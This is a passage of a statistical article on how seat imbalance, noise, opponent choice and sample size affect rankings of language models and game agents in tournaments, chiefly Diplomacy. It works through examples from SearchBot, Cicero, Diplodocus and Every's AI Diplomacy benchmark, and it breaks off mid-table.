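# Seat asymmetry, variance and sample size in multi-agent LLM tournaments

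## What a tournament ranking estimates

In a tournament of large language models, researchers have several models play a game against one another and rank them by their results. Diplomacy, poker and Werewolf (a party game of secret identities) are popular choices because they require planning, bluffing and persuasion, which exam-style tests barely measure. But players in these games rarely start with equal chances. One may have a stronger country, act last, or draw a secret role that wins more often. Results also vary widely from game to game, and tournaments tend to be short because every game costs money to run, so a model may rank first because of luck and the positions it was given.

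### Diplomacy, and how a language model plays it

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling one European power just before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and each centre lets its owner maintain one army or fleet. Every turn, the players negotiate openly or in private, and their promises are not binding. They then write orders in secret, and all orders take effect simultaneously. All units are equally strong, so an attack succeeds only with more support than the defence has, and that support often has to come from a rival. The game uses no dice or cards. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright, which is called a solo. Short of that, the surviving players can agree to a draw. Negotiation is called press, and full-press games allow it while no-press games forbid it.

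A seat is the starting position a player gets. Depending on the game, it can be a colour, a place in the turn order, or a role with its own secret information or abilities. In Diplomacy, the seats are the seven powers, and they are unequal. Russia begins with four units and every other power with three, and the powers differ in their neighbours and coastlines.

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it needs software to describe the board, pass on messages and convert its replies into moves. This software, including its prompts, is called the harness. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for the full-press game. It lists every unit's position, the owner of each centre, each unit's nearest enemies and neighbouring territories, and every legal move. The models exchange messages for a few rounds and then submit orders in a fixed notation,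 such as "A Par-Pic" for an army moving from Paris to Picardy. If a reply is late, garbled or illegal, the harness prompts the model again, and if that fails, it orders the units to hold.

Such details can decide games. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to urge attack, the small model Devstral-Small went from 3 wins in 10 games as France to 9 in 10. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues report in *AutoHarness* (2026) that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a Kaggle chess contest. They had the same model write code to filter out illegal moves. With that filter, it won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games, while Pro won 38.2%.

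*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks only pairs of model and harness. In a side experiment with the card game Splendor, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max outranked 33.3% of its opponents under the OpenCode harness and 91.7% under Qwen Code. The size of that jump may be unreliable, since it rests on six matches per harness. In the main tournament, with twelve Splendor matches per pair and a different mix of opponents, the same switch raised the share by 21 percentage points rather than 58. Either way, a ranking describes models in their harnesses, even where the table names only the model.

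### From a finished game to a number

A drawn game of Diplomacy has no obvious numerical result. Researchers often use the sum-of-squares score, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, define as a player's squared centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Suppose three players survive to the end:

| Player | Centres | Share of centres | Centres squared | Score |
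|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 47.1% | 256 | 58.7% |
| B | 12 | 35.3% | 144 | 33.0% |
| C | 6 | 17.6% | 36 | 8.3% |
| Total | 34 | 100% | 436 | 100% |

Squaring favours the leader. If A took one more centre from C, A's score would rise by 4.4 percentage points, to 63.1%. A solo win scores 100%. Because the scores in each game add up to 100%, seven equally good players in equal seats would each average about 14.3%.

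### The parts of a result

A tournament ranking orders models by their estimated expected results. A model's expected result is the average it would reach over unlimited games, covering every seat, every mix of opponents and every kind of luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an ordinary test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Similarly, the games in a tournament, whether twenty or two hundred, are a sample of all the games that could have been played.

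A simple model splits any single result into parts:

**result = average + model effect + seat effect + model-by-seat interaction + opponents' effect + noise**

Suppose the average result in a game is 30 points. A good model adds 4 and a favourable seat adds 3. This model plays this seat slightly worse than its general skill would suggest, which subtracts 1. Weak opponents add 5, and bad luck subtracts 6. The scoresheet records only the total, 35.

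The seat effect is what a seat contributes whichever model plays it, while the interaction is what it adds for a particular model. Interactions are hard to measure because noise can make them look larger than they are. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simpler version of the statistical model to about 40,000 matches across 50 computer-generated two-player betting games. The margin in chips equals one model's strength minus the other's, plus noise, and seats drop out because each model plays both sides. *GENSTRAT* then estimated how much a model's strength varied from game to game, which is an interaction between model and game rather than model and seat. Subtracting the part due to noise reduced the ratio of this variance to the variance in overall strength from 0.62 to 0.34. Noise should inflate interaction estimates in the same way in a tournament with few games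 per seat, so a model that seems to play one power especially well may only have been lucky with it.

Opponents can affect a score more than anything else in the formula. Jacob and colleagues entered their own no-press Diplomacy agent against six copies of DipNet, an older agent that imitates human play. Their agent averaged 54.8%, and the rival agent BRBot averaged 67.3% in the same position. When they instead filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, their agent averaged 32.9% and BRBot 16.1%. If opponents affected every agent's score equally, changing them could not have reversed the order of the two agents. The simple model omits the fact that some agents do well only against certain opponents. A model's rating therefore holds only relative to its field, the set of opponents it faces.

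Some tournaments show smaller swings. In *SocialGym* (2026), ratings against stronger, similar and weaker opponents differed from overall ratings by an average of 8 Elo points. Between two equal players, that changes the chance of winning by about one percentage point. The ranking was also stable when *SocialGym* rated early and late seats separately. However, the paper grouped opponents by strength, and that comparison could miss a model that exploits one style of play.

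The remaining variation is noise. There is plenty of it even in a game without dice, because language models choose their words partly at random, and a differently worded opening message can lead to a different alliance. *RevengeBench* (2026) attributes the differences between repeated runs against identical opponents to random numbers inside the game engine, shuffling in the surrounding code, and the model's own variability. Setting a seed, the number that fixes a game's random events, can make the engine and the shuffling repeatable, but does not by itself make the model's responses repeatable.

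The resulting scatter is large compared with that of other tests. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) compared ten models at five classic two-player games. The share of distinguishable model pairs levelled off only at about 150 repetitions, whereas earlier work on question-answering tests had found that about five repetitions made estimates considerably steadier.

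### Luck shrinks, bias stays

Suppose a model plays 20 games and averages 41 points, with a standard deviation of 7. The standard deviation is roughly how far a single result typically falls from the average. The standard error is roughly how far the average itself typically falls from the true expected result because of chance. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games, here 7 / √20, or about 1.6 points.

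A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives 41 ± 3.1, or 37.9 to 44.1. If someone repeated the whole tournament many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the expected result. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes 80 games, and cutting it to a tenth takes 2,000.

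The multiplier 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. The standard correction for a sample of 20 raises the multiplier to 2.09 and the margin to 3.3. Even this correction assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve, and Diplomacy scores tend to cluster at elimination and at victory.

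All this concerns variance, the scatter that chance puts into an estimate. Bias is an error that points the same way every time. Take two models, A and B, of exactly equal strength, and a schedule that always gives A a seat worth 3 points more than B's. The standard deviation is again 7. For two independent averages, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A typical tournament would then show this:

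| Games per model | A's apparent lead | Standard error of the lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −1.3 to 7.3 |
| 80 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| 320 | 3.0 | 0.55 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 2.6 to 3.4 |

After 20 games the interval includes zero, so a careful reader would suspend judgement. After 2,000 games it is far from zero, and the same reader would confidently conclude that A is the better model. That conclusion is false, so in a sense the extra games left the reader worse off.

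A tournament can correct for seat effects by rotating the models so that each plays every seat equally often. The seat effect then adds the same amount to every model's average and cancels in comparisons. A model's interactions with the seats also cancel, because they are defined to average to zero across all seats. Putting every model in the same seat needs fewer games and also removes the seat effect from comparisons, but each model's interaction with that seat stays in its score, so the ranking may not hold for other seats.

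### What counts as one observation

The standard error formula suits a plain average, but ratings come from a longer calculation, so researchers usually estimate their uncertainty with the bootstrap. From 20 observed games, a computer draws 20 at random with replacement, so some games appear more than once and about seven do not appear at all. It recomputes the rating from this draw and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recomputed ratings is the interval. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole matches 5,000 times. Their two leading entrants were 0.2 percentage points apart, with an interval from −8.6 to 9.3, so their order in the table does not establish which is better. The bootstrap cannot detect bias, because if A had the better seat in every observed game, A also has it in every redraw.

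Both the formula and the bootstrap require independent observations. The unit of replication is the smallest piece of data that can be treated as independent, and it is usually larger than it looks. A game of Diplomacy yields seven scores and hundreds of orders, but it counts as only one observation. The scores must add up to 100%, so a higher score for one player lowers the combined score of the others, and each order depends on those before it.

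*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In 9,017 card plays from 425 human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, plays failed 26.16 percentage points less often than the literal content of the players' hints would predict. Plays within a game share a deck and a history, so the single play cannot be the unit. With whole games as the unit, the 95% interval ran from 25.31 to 26.99. But the same partners met repeatedly. Analyzing the same plays with the 95 pairs of partners as the unit left the estimate unchanged but gave an interval from 24.05 to 28.28, two and a half times as wide. Miller found a larger difference in a reading test with several questions per passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

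Organisers sometimes create the dependence on purpose. Shadarevian and colleagues used mirrored games, playing each deal twice from one seed with the seats swapped. Each model plays both sides of the same deal, which removes some of the luck from the comparison. Because the matches are paired, the 40,412 matches amount to 20,206 observations.

Anyone who sets up a tournament therefore has to decide who sits where, which randomness the games share, and what counts as one observation.

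## Unequal powers in Diplomacy, and a 116-game test corrected for them

Diplomacy players have logged their results for decades, so anyone can estimate the seat effects of the seven powers from thousands of human games. These estimates show how much an unbalanced assignment of powers could distort a ranking, although the powers that are easy or hard for humans may not be the same for language models.

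### Solo rates in human games

In *The Statistician*, a series of articles for the online magazine *The Diplomatic Pouch*, Burton counted the solos (outright wins) in 10,953 games on the standard map. France won 10.3% of these games and Italy 5.1%. In *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?*, a 2021 discussion on the forum of the playing site webDiplomacy, a contributor counted 37,831 ranked games from that site, then picked out 295 games in which the average stake was more than 100 of the site's points, a rough sign of experienced players. In the table, the first three columns of figures are Burton's and the last two come from the forum.

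| Power | All games (10,953) | No press (4,878) | Full press (5,492) | webDiplomacy (37,831) | High stakes (295) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.81% | 3.1% |
| England | 7.0% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.85% | 3.7% |
| France | 10.3% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 9.50% | 4.1% |
| Germany | 8.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% | 7.94% | 4.7% |
| Italy | 5.1% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 5.25% | 2.0% |
| Russia | 7.5% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 10.90% | 3.7% |
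| Turkey | 8.3% | 10.1% | 6.8% | 10.80% | 3.1% |
| Any solo | 52.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 59.05% | 24.4% |

Italy comes last in every column, but the leader changes. France is far ahead without press, but its solo rate is 5.3 percentage points lower with full press. That drop is almost nine standard errors, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. Russia's lead with full press, 455 solos to France's 424, is much less certain. Only one player can solo in a game, so the standard error of the difference between two solo counts is roughly the square root of their sum, here √879, or about 30. Russia's lead of 31 solos is therefore only about one standard error.

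On webDiplomacy, Russia and Turkey are nearly tied for first. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) assembled an even larger collection of 156,468 games of several kinds. In it, Turkey has the most solos (7.2%) and Italy again has the fewest (3.6%). The two collections probably share many games, so neither independently confirms the other.

The high-stakes games contain too few solos to rank the powers. Germany had the most, with 14, and Italy the fewest, with 6. The difference of 8 has a standard error of about √20, or 4.5, so it is 1.8 standard errors from zero. Even this exaggerates the evidence, because Germany and Italy were picked after the fact as the highest and lowest of seven powers. If all seven powers had been equally good, 72 solos would have been spread at least this unevenly about 70% of the time.

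Other contributors to the forum discussion doubted that results from the large samples reflect the map at all. One argued that statistics that include beginners' games show only which powers beginners find easy. Another had heard that Russia looked strong in old postal games largely because it gained most when opponents failed to send in orders. The scoring system matters too. About 70% of no-press games on the site ended in a solo when players earned points for each centre, against about 40% when the survivors of a draw split the points equally. Which power is best also depends on how much a draw is worth. Russia had the most solos on webDiplomacy but took part in fewer draws than Italy. When solos and draws are counted together, France did better than Russia, by 33.7% to 28.5%.

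Seat effects may also change when software plays. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compared Cicero, Meta's full-press agent, with human players of the same power over 24 games. Cicero finished with more centres on average, and its margin was larger for powers that need less coordination, such as Austria. As England, it had no advantage. These differences are uncertain because the 69 human players were spread over seven powers, about ten for each. Still, human seat effects vary with press, skill, scoring and missed orders, and a language model differs from a human player in more ways than a beginner differs from an expert. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the human figures hold for models, and even more so to subtract them from a model's score.

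### Small in one game, large in an average

The human figures are still useful for judging how much damage seat effects of this size could do. Count a solo as 1 and any other result as 0. On Burton's rates for all games, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The average solo rate of the seven powers is 7.44%.
2. France is 2.81 points above this average, Italy 2.38 below, and the others lie in between. The average of the seven squared deviations is 2.46 squared points, or 0.000246 with the rates written as fractions. This is the variance due to the seat.
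3. A yes-or-no result with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Here that is 0.0744 × 0.9256, or 0.0689. This is the total variance.
4. The seat's share is 0.000246 / 0.0689, or about 0.4%.

Knowing which power someone played would therefore barely help predict whether that person soloed. It would still be a mistake for organisers to ignore seats, because a tournament reports averages over many games.

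Suppose two equally good models play a long series, one always as France and the other always as Italy. The first has an expected advantage of 5.2 points in solo rate. With *n* games each, and the two series independent, the standard error of the difference is

**√[(0.1025 × 0.8975 + 0.0506 × 0.9494) / *n*] = 0.374 / √*n***

This equals 5.2 points when *n* is 52, and half of that when *n* is 208. At 208 games each, the expected lead is two standard errors, so about half of all such tournaments would report a statistically significant difference between two identical models. The figures depend heavily on press:

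| Burton's games | Best and worst power | Gap in solo rate | Seat's share of variance | Games each until the gap is one standard error | Until it is two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | France, Italy | 5.2 points | 0.4% | 52 | 208 |
| No press | France, Italy | 7.4 points | 0.8% | 30 | 120 |
| Full press | Russia, Italy | 3.7 points | 0.2% | 89 | 355 |

Unequal powers distort a model's average score when the model plays the same power in every game. If powers are drawn at random for each game, the draw adds only a little noise. It contributes a standard deviation of 1.6 points per game, compared with 26 for the result as a whole. After 100 games, the draw typically moves a model's average by about 0.16 points, while all sources of luck together move it by 2.6.

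### SearchBot's 116 games against people

A test against human players shows how to correct for unequal powers. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) built SearchBot, an agent that learned from human games and searches one turn ahead before it moves. It played anonymously in 116 no-press games on webDiplomacy, with a randomly assigned power each time. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. Its average score was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 14.3% for an average player.

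The random draw gave the bot 19 games as France and only 14 as Italy. Gray and colleagues therefore also reported a score in which every power counts equally. They published the figures for each power, along with the average human score for that power in past games on the site:

| Power | Games | Bot's score ± standard error | Human average | Bot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 17 | 31.4% ± 9.4 | 11.0% | +20.4 |
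| England | 16 | 38.0% ± 10.1 | 12.6% | +25.4 |
| France | 19 | 19.0% ± 6.2 | 16.9% | +2.1 |
| Germany | 16 | 36.8% ± 8.0 | 15.0% | +21.8 |
| Italy | 14 | 31.5% ± 10.5 | 11.6% | +19.9 |
| Russia | 18 | 17.6% ± 7.6 | 14.8% | +2.8 |
| Turkey | 16 | 14.6% ± 7.0 | 18.2% | −3.6 |

The power-normalised score is the plain average of the seven means, and its standard error combines the seven separate errors:

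**score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₇) / 7**

**standard error = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₇²) / 7**

The means add up to 188.9, and dividing by the seven powers gives 27.0%. The squared errors add up to 510, and dividing the square root of that, 22.6, by seven gives a standard error of 3.2 points. The published result, 26.9% ± 3.3%, differs only slightly. It is 3.8 standard errors above an even one-seventh share, 14.3%, so the bot was clearly better than the average player on the site.

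The correction raised the bot's score by 0.3 points because the bot did badly as France and Russia, the two powers it drew most often. By human standards, though, its draw was slightly lucky. An average human playing the same mix of powers would have scored 14.4% instead of 14.3%, so an adjustment based on human results would have lowered the bot's score by 0.1 points. Both adjustments are tiny, but they show that one based on human results can go in the wrong direction for an agent whose strengths differ from those of humans.

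Equal weighting reduces precision somewhat, because the powers with few games count as much as the others. For SearchBot the loss was negligible. If single games are equally noisy for all powers, the formula gives the 116 games the same precision as about 115 perfectly balanced ones. If the bot had played only 4 games as Italy, with the other 112 spread evenly, that figure would have been about 86. In a short test without a planned rotation of powers, the method can fail altogether. If 20 games assign powers at random, there is about a 30% chance that at least one power never comes up, which leaves no results to average for that power.

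The scoring rule and the changes made to the bot during the test matter more than the powers. Most of the games split the points of a draw equally among the survivors. When Gray and colleagues rescored every game with the sum-of-squares score, the bot's average rose to 30.9% ± 3.5%, a change more than ten times as large as the correction for powers. The games were also spread over three months, during which the researchers fixed serious bugs, improved the search and updated the model, so the 116-game average combines results from several versions of the bot.

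The scores for individual powers are less certain, because each rests on 14 to 19 games. The standard error of the whole test implies that a single game's score has a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. The spread is this wide because most games end near zero and a few end at 100%. The 95% interval is about 1% to 28% for Turkey and 18% to 58% for England. Gray and colleagues warned that the sample was small, but suggested that the bot was especially good with the central powers Austria, Germany and Italy, which people find difficult. However, its best result was with England, in a corner of the map.

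The bot may still have gained more from some powers than from others, but the evidence is weak. The seven advantages in the last column have a variance of about 139 squared points, and the published standard errors imply that noise alone would produce about 73, roughly half of that. The comparison is also imperfect because the human averages use the sum-of-squares score and most of the bot's games did not.

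SearchBot's calculations suggest that it would rate the seats differently from people. Gray and colleagues printed one run of its search for the opening turn, with an estimate of every power's final score. The estimates were 21.3% for Germany and 6.6% for Russia, while in human games the two powers score almost the same, 15.0% and 14.8%. One run on one turn is weak evidence, but it is another reason to measure seat effects with the players that a tournament uses.

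### One agent against six copies of another

Many of SearchBot's games against people took one to two months, so researchers mostly test programs against each other. The usual design puts one agent in one seat and fills the other six with copies of a second agent. If the two are equally good, the single agent should average one seventh, or 14.3%.

That benchmark is exact only if the single agent plays every power equally often. The expected scores of seven identical players add up to 100% however unequal the seats are, so they average one seventh, but the expected score in a particular seat can be quite different. In Burton's no-press games, France took 22% of all solos and Italy 9.5%. If the same held among copies of one agent, a copy that always played France would seem stronger than the others. When Duffy and colleagues test models as France against six copies of one other model, they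 can compare the tested models with one another but cannot treat 14.3% as the score expected of a model equal in strength to its opponents.

The benchmark also changes with the number of seats an agent fills. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats. If all players were equally good and all seats equally strong, Cicero would be expected to win about 14 games. The result still favours Cicero, by about six wins.

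Gray and colleagues ran a balanced version of the one-against-six test with two leading human players, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. The experts played 35 games against each of three bots, five with each power. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the improved imitation model inside SearchBot, and 5.7% against SearchBot itself. Against SearchBot, they scored 40% as France, the equivalent of two outright wins in five games, and nothing with the other six powers. Because of about two games, SearchBot would have looked easy to beat in a test confined to France and unbeatable in one that left France out.

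Even with the powers balanced, the design has another weakness, because six identical opponents are an unusual field. *No Press Diplomacy* compared two versions of DipNet, one that only imitated people and one that had trained further by playing itself. In 1,000 games for each arrangement, the self-trained version soloed in 14.0% of games against six imitators, while the imitator soloed in 6.2% against six self-trained opponents. The two versions' skill ratings did not differ significantly in the paper's other tournament, which drew every player at random from a pool of agents. The imitator's rating there was 28.1 and the self-trained version's was 27.4.

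Gray and colleagues found that which of two agents scored higher depended on the opponent. BRBot, which computes the best reply to the imitation model, scored 69.3% against six copies of that model, while SearchBot scored 52.7%. But one BRBot scored 11.1% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots. BRBot was better at exploiting a predictable opponent and worse against a stronger one. One-against-six results with only one type of opponent would not have shown this difference.

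Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, chose mixed tables partly for this reason. They also point out that two equally well-trained agents can each look very weak among copies of the other, because each has learned habits of cooperation that the other does not share. An agent that misreads unfamiliar habits does badly when all six other players have them, but may do well enough when only one or two do.

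Their alternative was to add the tested agent to a pool of eight others and draw all seven players at random from that pool. They kept only games in which the tested agent appeared at least once, and used 1,000 games per test. The result averages over many combinations of opponents but still depends on which agents are in the pool. SearchBot scored 7% ± 1% in this pool, compared with an average of 51.1% against six copies of DipNet.

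Researchers still use the one-against-six design for language models. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained DipLLM, a version of the small open-weight language model Llama 3 8B, to play no-press Diplomacy. They tested it in a pool of five agents. Each game involved only two of them, with one playing against six copies of the other, and each agent's score is its average over several such pairings. DipLLM scored 23.0%, and Cicero, with its search switched off, scored 20.8%. In a second pool, against the general-purpose models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, DipLLM averaged 60.7%.

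Xu and colleagues do not report how many games they played or how they chose the single agent's power. The seat effects cancel if all the agents played the same mix of powers, but if the mix differed, the powers could have produced a lead as small as 2.2 points.

The published standard errors do not fill the gap, because they cannot all be correct for the same set of games. DipLLM won 22.3% ± 0.2 of its games, survived without winning in 50.3% ± 0.7 and was eliminated in 27.4% ± 0.1. An error of 0.2 points on the win rate would take about 43,000 independent games, but an error of 0.7 on the survival rate would take only about 5,000. The three rates also add up to 100%, so the error of one cannot be larger than the other two errors combined, yet 0.7 is larger than 0.2 + 0.1. DipLLM may well be the better agent, but the precision of the comparison is unknown.

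### Correcting for the powers inside a rating

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested their agents against people in a tournament of 200 no-press games. Each game had one agent and six human players, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. Four agents played 50 games each: two versions of the new agent (Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low), a newly trained version of BRBot, and DORA, which had learned without any human games. Sixty-two people took part, some in dozens of games and others in only one or two.

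Averaging over the powers, as Gray and colleagues did, would not work for most of these people, since nobody can play seven powers in five games. Bakhtin and colleagues instead estimated the value of each power together with the strength of each player. Their model is an extension of the Elo system from chess:

**expected share of the score is proportional to 10^((r + b) / 400)**

Here *r* is the player's rating and *b* is the advantage of the power. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected share by ten relative to an unchanged opponent's. The model fits the ratings and the seven seat values to all 200 games at once, pulling every rating mildly towards zero so that a few lucky games cannot produce an extreme one. A player who scored well with good powers gets a lower rating than one who scored the same with poor powers. The model also adjusts for the strength of the opponents.

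The middle column below gives the fitted seat values. The last column converts them into each power's expected share if all seven players were equally strong.

| Power | Advantage in Elo points | Expected share among equal players |
|---|---|---|
| France | +59 | 19.7% |
| Turkey | +27 | 16.4% |
| Germany | +18 | 15.6% |
| Russia | −16 | 12.8% |
| Italy | −21 | 12.4% |
| Austria | −24 | 12.2% |
| England | −43 | 10.9% |

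These effects are large compared with the differences between good players. France is worth 102 points more than England, while only 85 points separate the first-ranked player, Diplodocus-High, from the eighth. The adjustments for powers and opponents, along with the pull towards zero, changed the order near the top. A human player who averaged 25% over 13 games was rated 162 and finished second, ahead of Diplodocus-Low, which averaged 26% but was rated 152.

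The seat values are also estimates. The agents' published errors imply that a single game's score has a standard deviation of about 28 points, so a power's average over 200 games has a standard error of about 2. France's advantage is large compared with that error, but the order of Russia, Italy and Austria could be due to chance.

Fitting the powers inside the rating clearly helps with players who have few games, because all the other players' results help to estimate what each power is worth. These estimates also come from the tournament itself rather than from old records. However, the model assumes that each power has the same value for every player. If an agent plays Austria far better than people do, part of that success raises its estimated general strength, by an amount that depends on how often it happened to draw Austria. Averaging over the powers avoids this assumption but needs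 a reasonable number of games with every one of them.

Correcting for seats could not remove the remaining noise. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% ± 4% and BRBot 23% ± 4%, a difference of 4 points with a standard error of 5.7. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore wrote that, from the tournament alone, they could not clearly separate their agents from BRBot or prove them better than the best human players. The highest average, 35%, belonged to a person who played two games. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

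The researchers also asked three expert players to judge the agents from game records, without knowing which agent was which. Each expert received seven games by every agent, one with each power, and no two experts saw the same game. All three named one of the two Diplodocus agents as the strongest, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, and another called it very weak.

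## Always France, twenty games each

In June 2025 the newsletter and software company Every began streaming games of full-press Diplomacy between general-purpose language models that had no special training for the game. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, seven of which played at a time. Every's stated aims were to get to know the models, create a benchmark and entertain. *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) reports that the project nearly failed. The first harness gave the models long tables of territories, units and possible moves, and the models issued random and often illegal orders. They could play only after the developers rewrote the position as short plain-text summaries and gave each model a private diary and a rating for every rival, from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally).

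Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* mentions dozens of games, some lasting 36 hours, and describes them through anecdotes. In one, OpenAI's o3 organised a coalition against Germany while secretly keeping Germany alive, then won the game itself. These anecdotes show that a model can behave a certain way, but not how often it does or which model is stronger. Eighteen models and seven powers make 126 combinations, and each game covers seven of them, so it would take at least 18 games for every model to play every power once. In 36 games with random line-ups, any two models would meet about five times. The newsletter also says that DeepSeek's R1 changed personality depending on the country it played. That would be a model-by-seat interaction, and a couple of games per country are far too few to confirm it.

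For their benchmark, Duffy and colleagues kept everything constant except the tested model. Each model played France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral-Small, with three rounds of negotiation per phase and a final year of 1925. They said they chose this design because the results varied widely. Since the seat and opponents are always the same, differences in them can't add to the variance or favour one tested model over another.

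### A score made of years and centres

Most of these games need a score for something other than a win. The benchmark uses

**game score = years survived + centres at the end + (final year − year of victory, for a winner)**

Years evidently count from 1900, since the published averages lie between 29 and 42. A winner receives the full 25 years for survival, regardless of when it wins.

| Outcome for France | Years | Centres | Bonus | Score |
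|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Survives to 1925 with 5 centres | 25 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centres | 25 | 17 | 0 | 42 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |

A last-minute solo scores only one point more than 17 centres, whereas sum-of-squares scoring would count it as a total victory. Winning a year earlier is worth the same as one more centre.

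Different records can produce the same average. The lowest-ranked model, Google's gemma-3-12b, averaged 29.4, about what France would score if it survived every game with four or five centres, one or two more than the three it starts with. The leader, o3, could have reached its average of 41.2 by finishing every game with about 16 centres, or by winning half its games in 1915 and doing no better than gemma-3-12b in the rest.

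### Which models the table separates

The published table gives each average with an unlabelled margin. The margins are almost certainly 95% confidence intervals, because reading them that way reproduces a p-value that Duffy and colleagues report elsewhere. The last column converts each margin into the standard deviation of a single game by dividing it by 1.96 and multiplying by √20.

| Model | Game score | 95% interval | Standard deviation of one game |
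|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 38.1 to 44.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 36.9 to 44.3 | 8.4 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 36.8 to 42.2 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 36.5 to 41.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 36.2 to 41.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 35.6 to 40.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 33.3 to 37.5 | 4.8 |
| c4ai-command-a | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 31.5 to 34.1 | 3.0 |
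| gpt-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 31.2 to 33.4 | 2.5 |
| qwen3-30b-a3b | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 30.3 to 32.9 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 30.0 to 32.2 | 2.5 |
| gemma-3-12b | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 28.4 to 30.4 | 2.3 |

Margins combine the same way as standard errors, so the difference between o3 and Llama-3.3-70B is 3.1 ± 4.0, which includes zero. These two are the furthest apart of the top six, and none of the 15 pairs within that group differs significantly, so any of the six could be the best.

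Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. The intervals of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B overlap slightly, but the interval for their difference, 5.2 ± 4.3, excludes zero.

The table separates the groups much better. Each of the top six beats each of the bottom five by at least 5.3 points, well beyond the combined margin. Forty-four of the 66 possible pairs differ significantly at the 5% level.

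The results are also noisiest for the strongest models. A weak model nearly always ends with a handful of centres, while a strong one sometimes wins early and sometimes gets stuck. Twenty games therefore measure gemma-3-12b's performance about three times as precisely as o3's, although readers mostly want to know which model came first.

Duffy and colleagues also checked their ranking against Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found a correlation of 0.65. With only twelve models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89, so the result supports a general connection between the two rankings but is weak evidence about any one model's position. For example, Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest Arena score of the twelve but finished sixth at Diplomacy.

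### Sixty-six chances to be wrong

A 5% significance level means that two equally good models will appear different in about one comparison out of 20. Twelve models make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good, the table would contain 66 × 0.05 = 3.3 false differences on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 72%. That chance would be 97% if the pairs were independent, but they share models, so one model's lucky average produces several false differences together.

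The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 66 comparisons, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.05 / 66, or 0.076%, and a difference has to exceed 3.37 standard errors instead of 1.96. Of the 44 significant pairs, 34 remain, though a correction for small samples would remove one or two more. All 30 comparisons between the top six and the bottom five pass, so the division into a strong and a weak group does not depend on having tested many pairs. Qwen3-235B-A22B no longer differs significantly from any model above it or from the three just below it.

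Someone who picks out the largest gaps from the finished table needs the correction, but someone who decided before the tournament to compare two particular models does not.

### o3 and Kimi-K2, with and without press

Duffy and colleagues did examine one pair closely. In their full-press games, the other powers stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army, but not with Kimi-K2. The researchers suspected that good relations might slow a model down by making it reluctant to attack its friends. They therefore ran the same benchmark for both models without press:

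| | o3's lead | p-value | Implied standard error | 95% interval |
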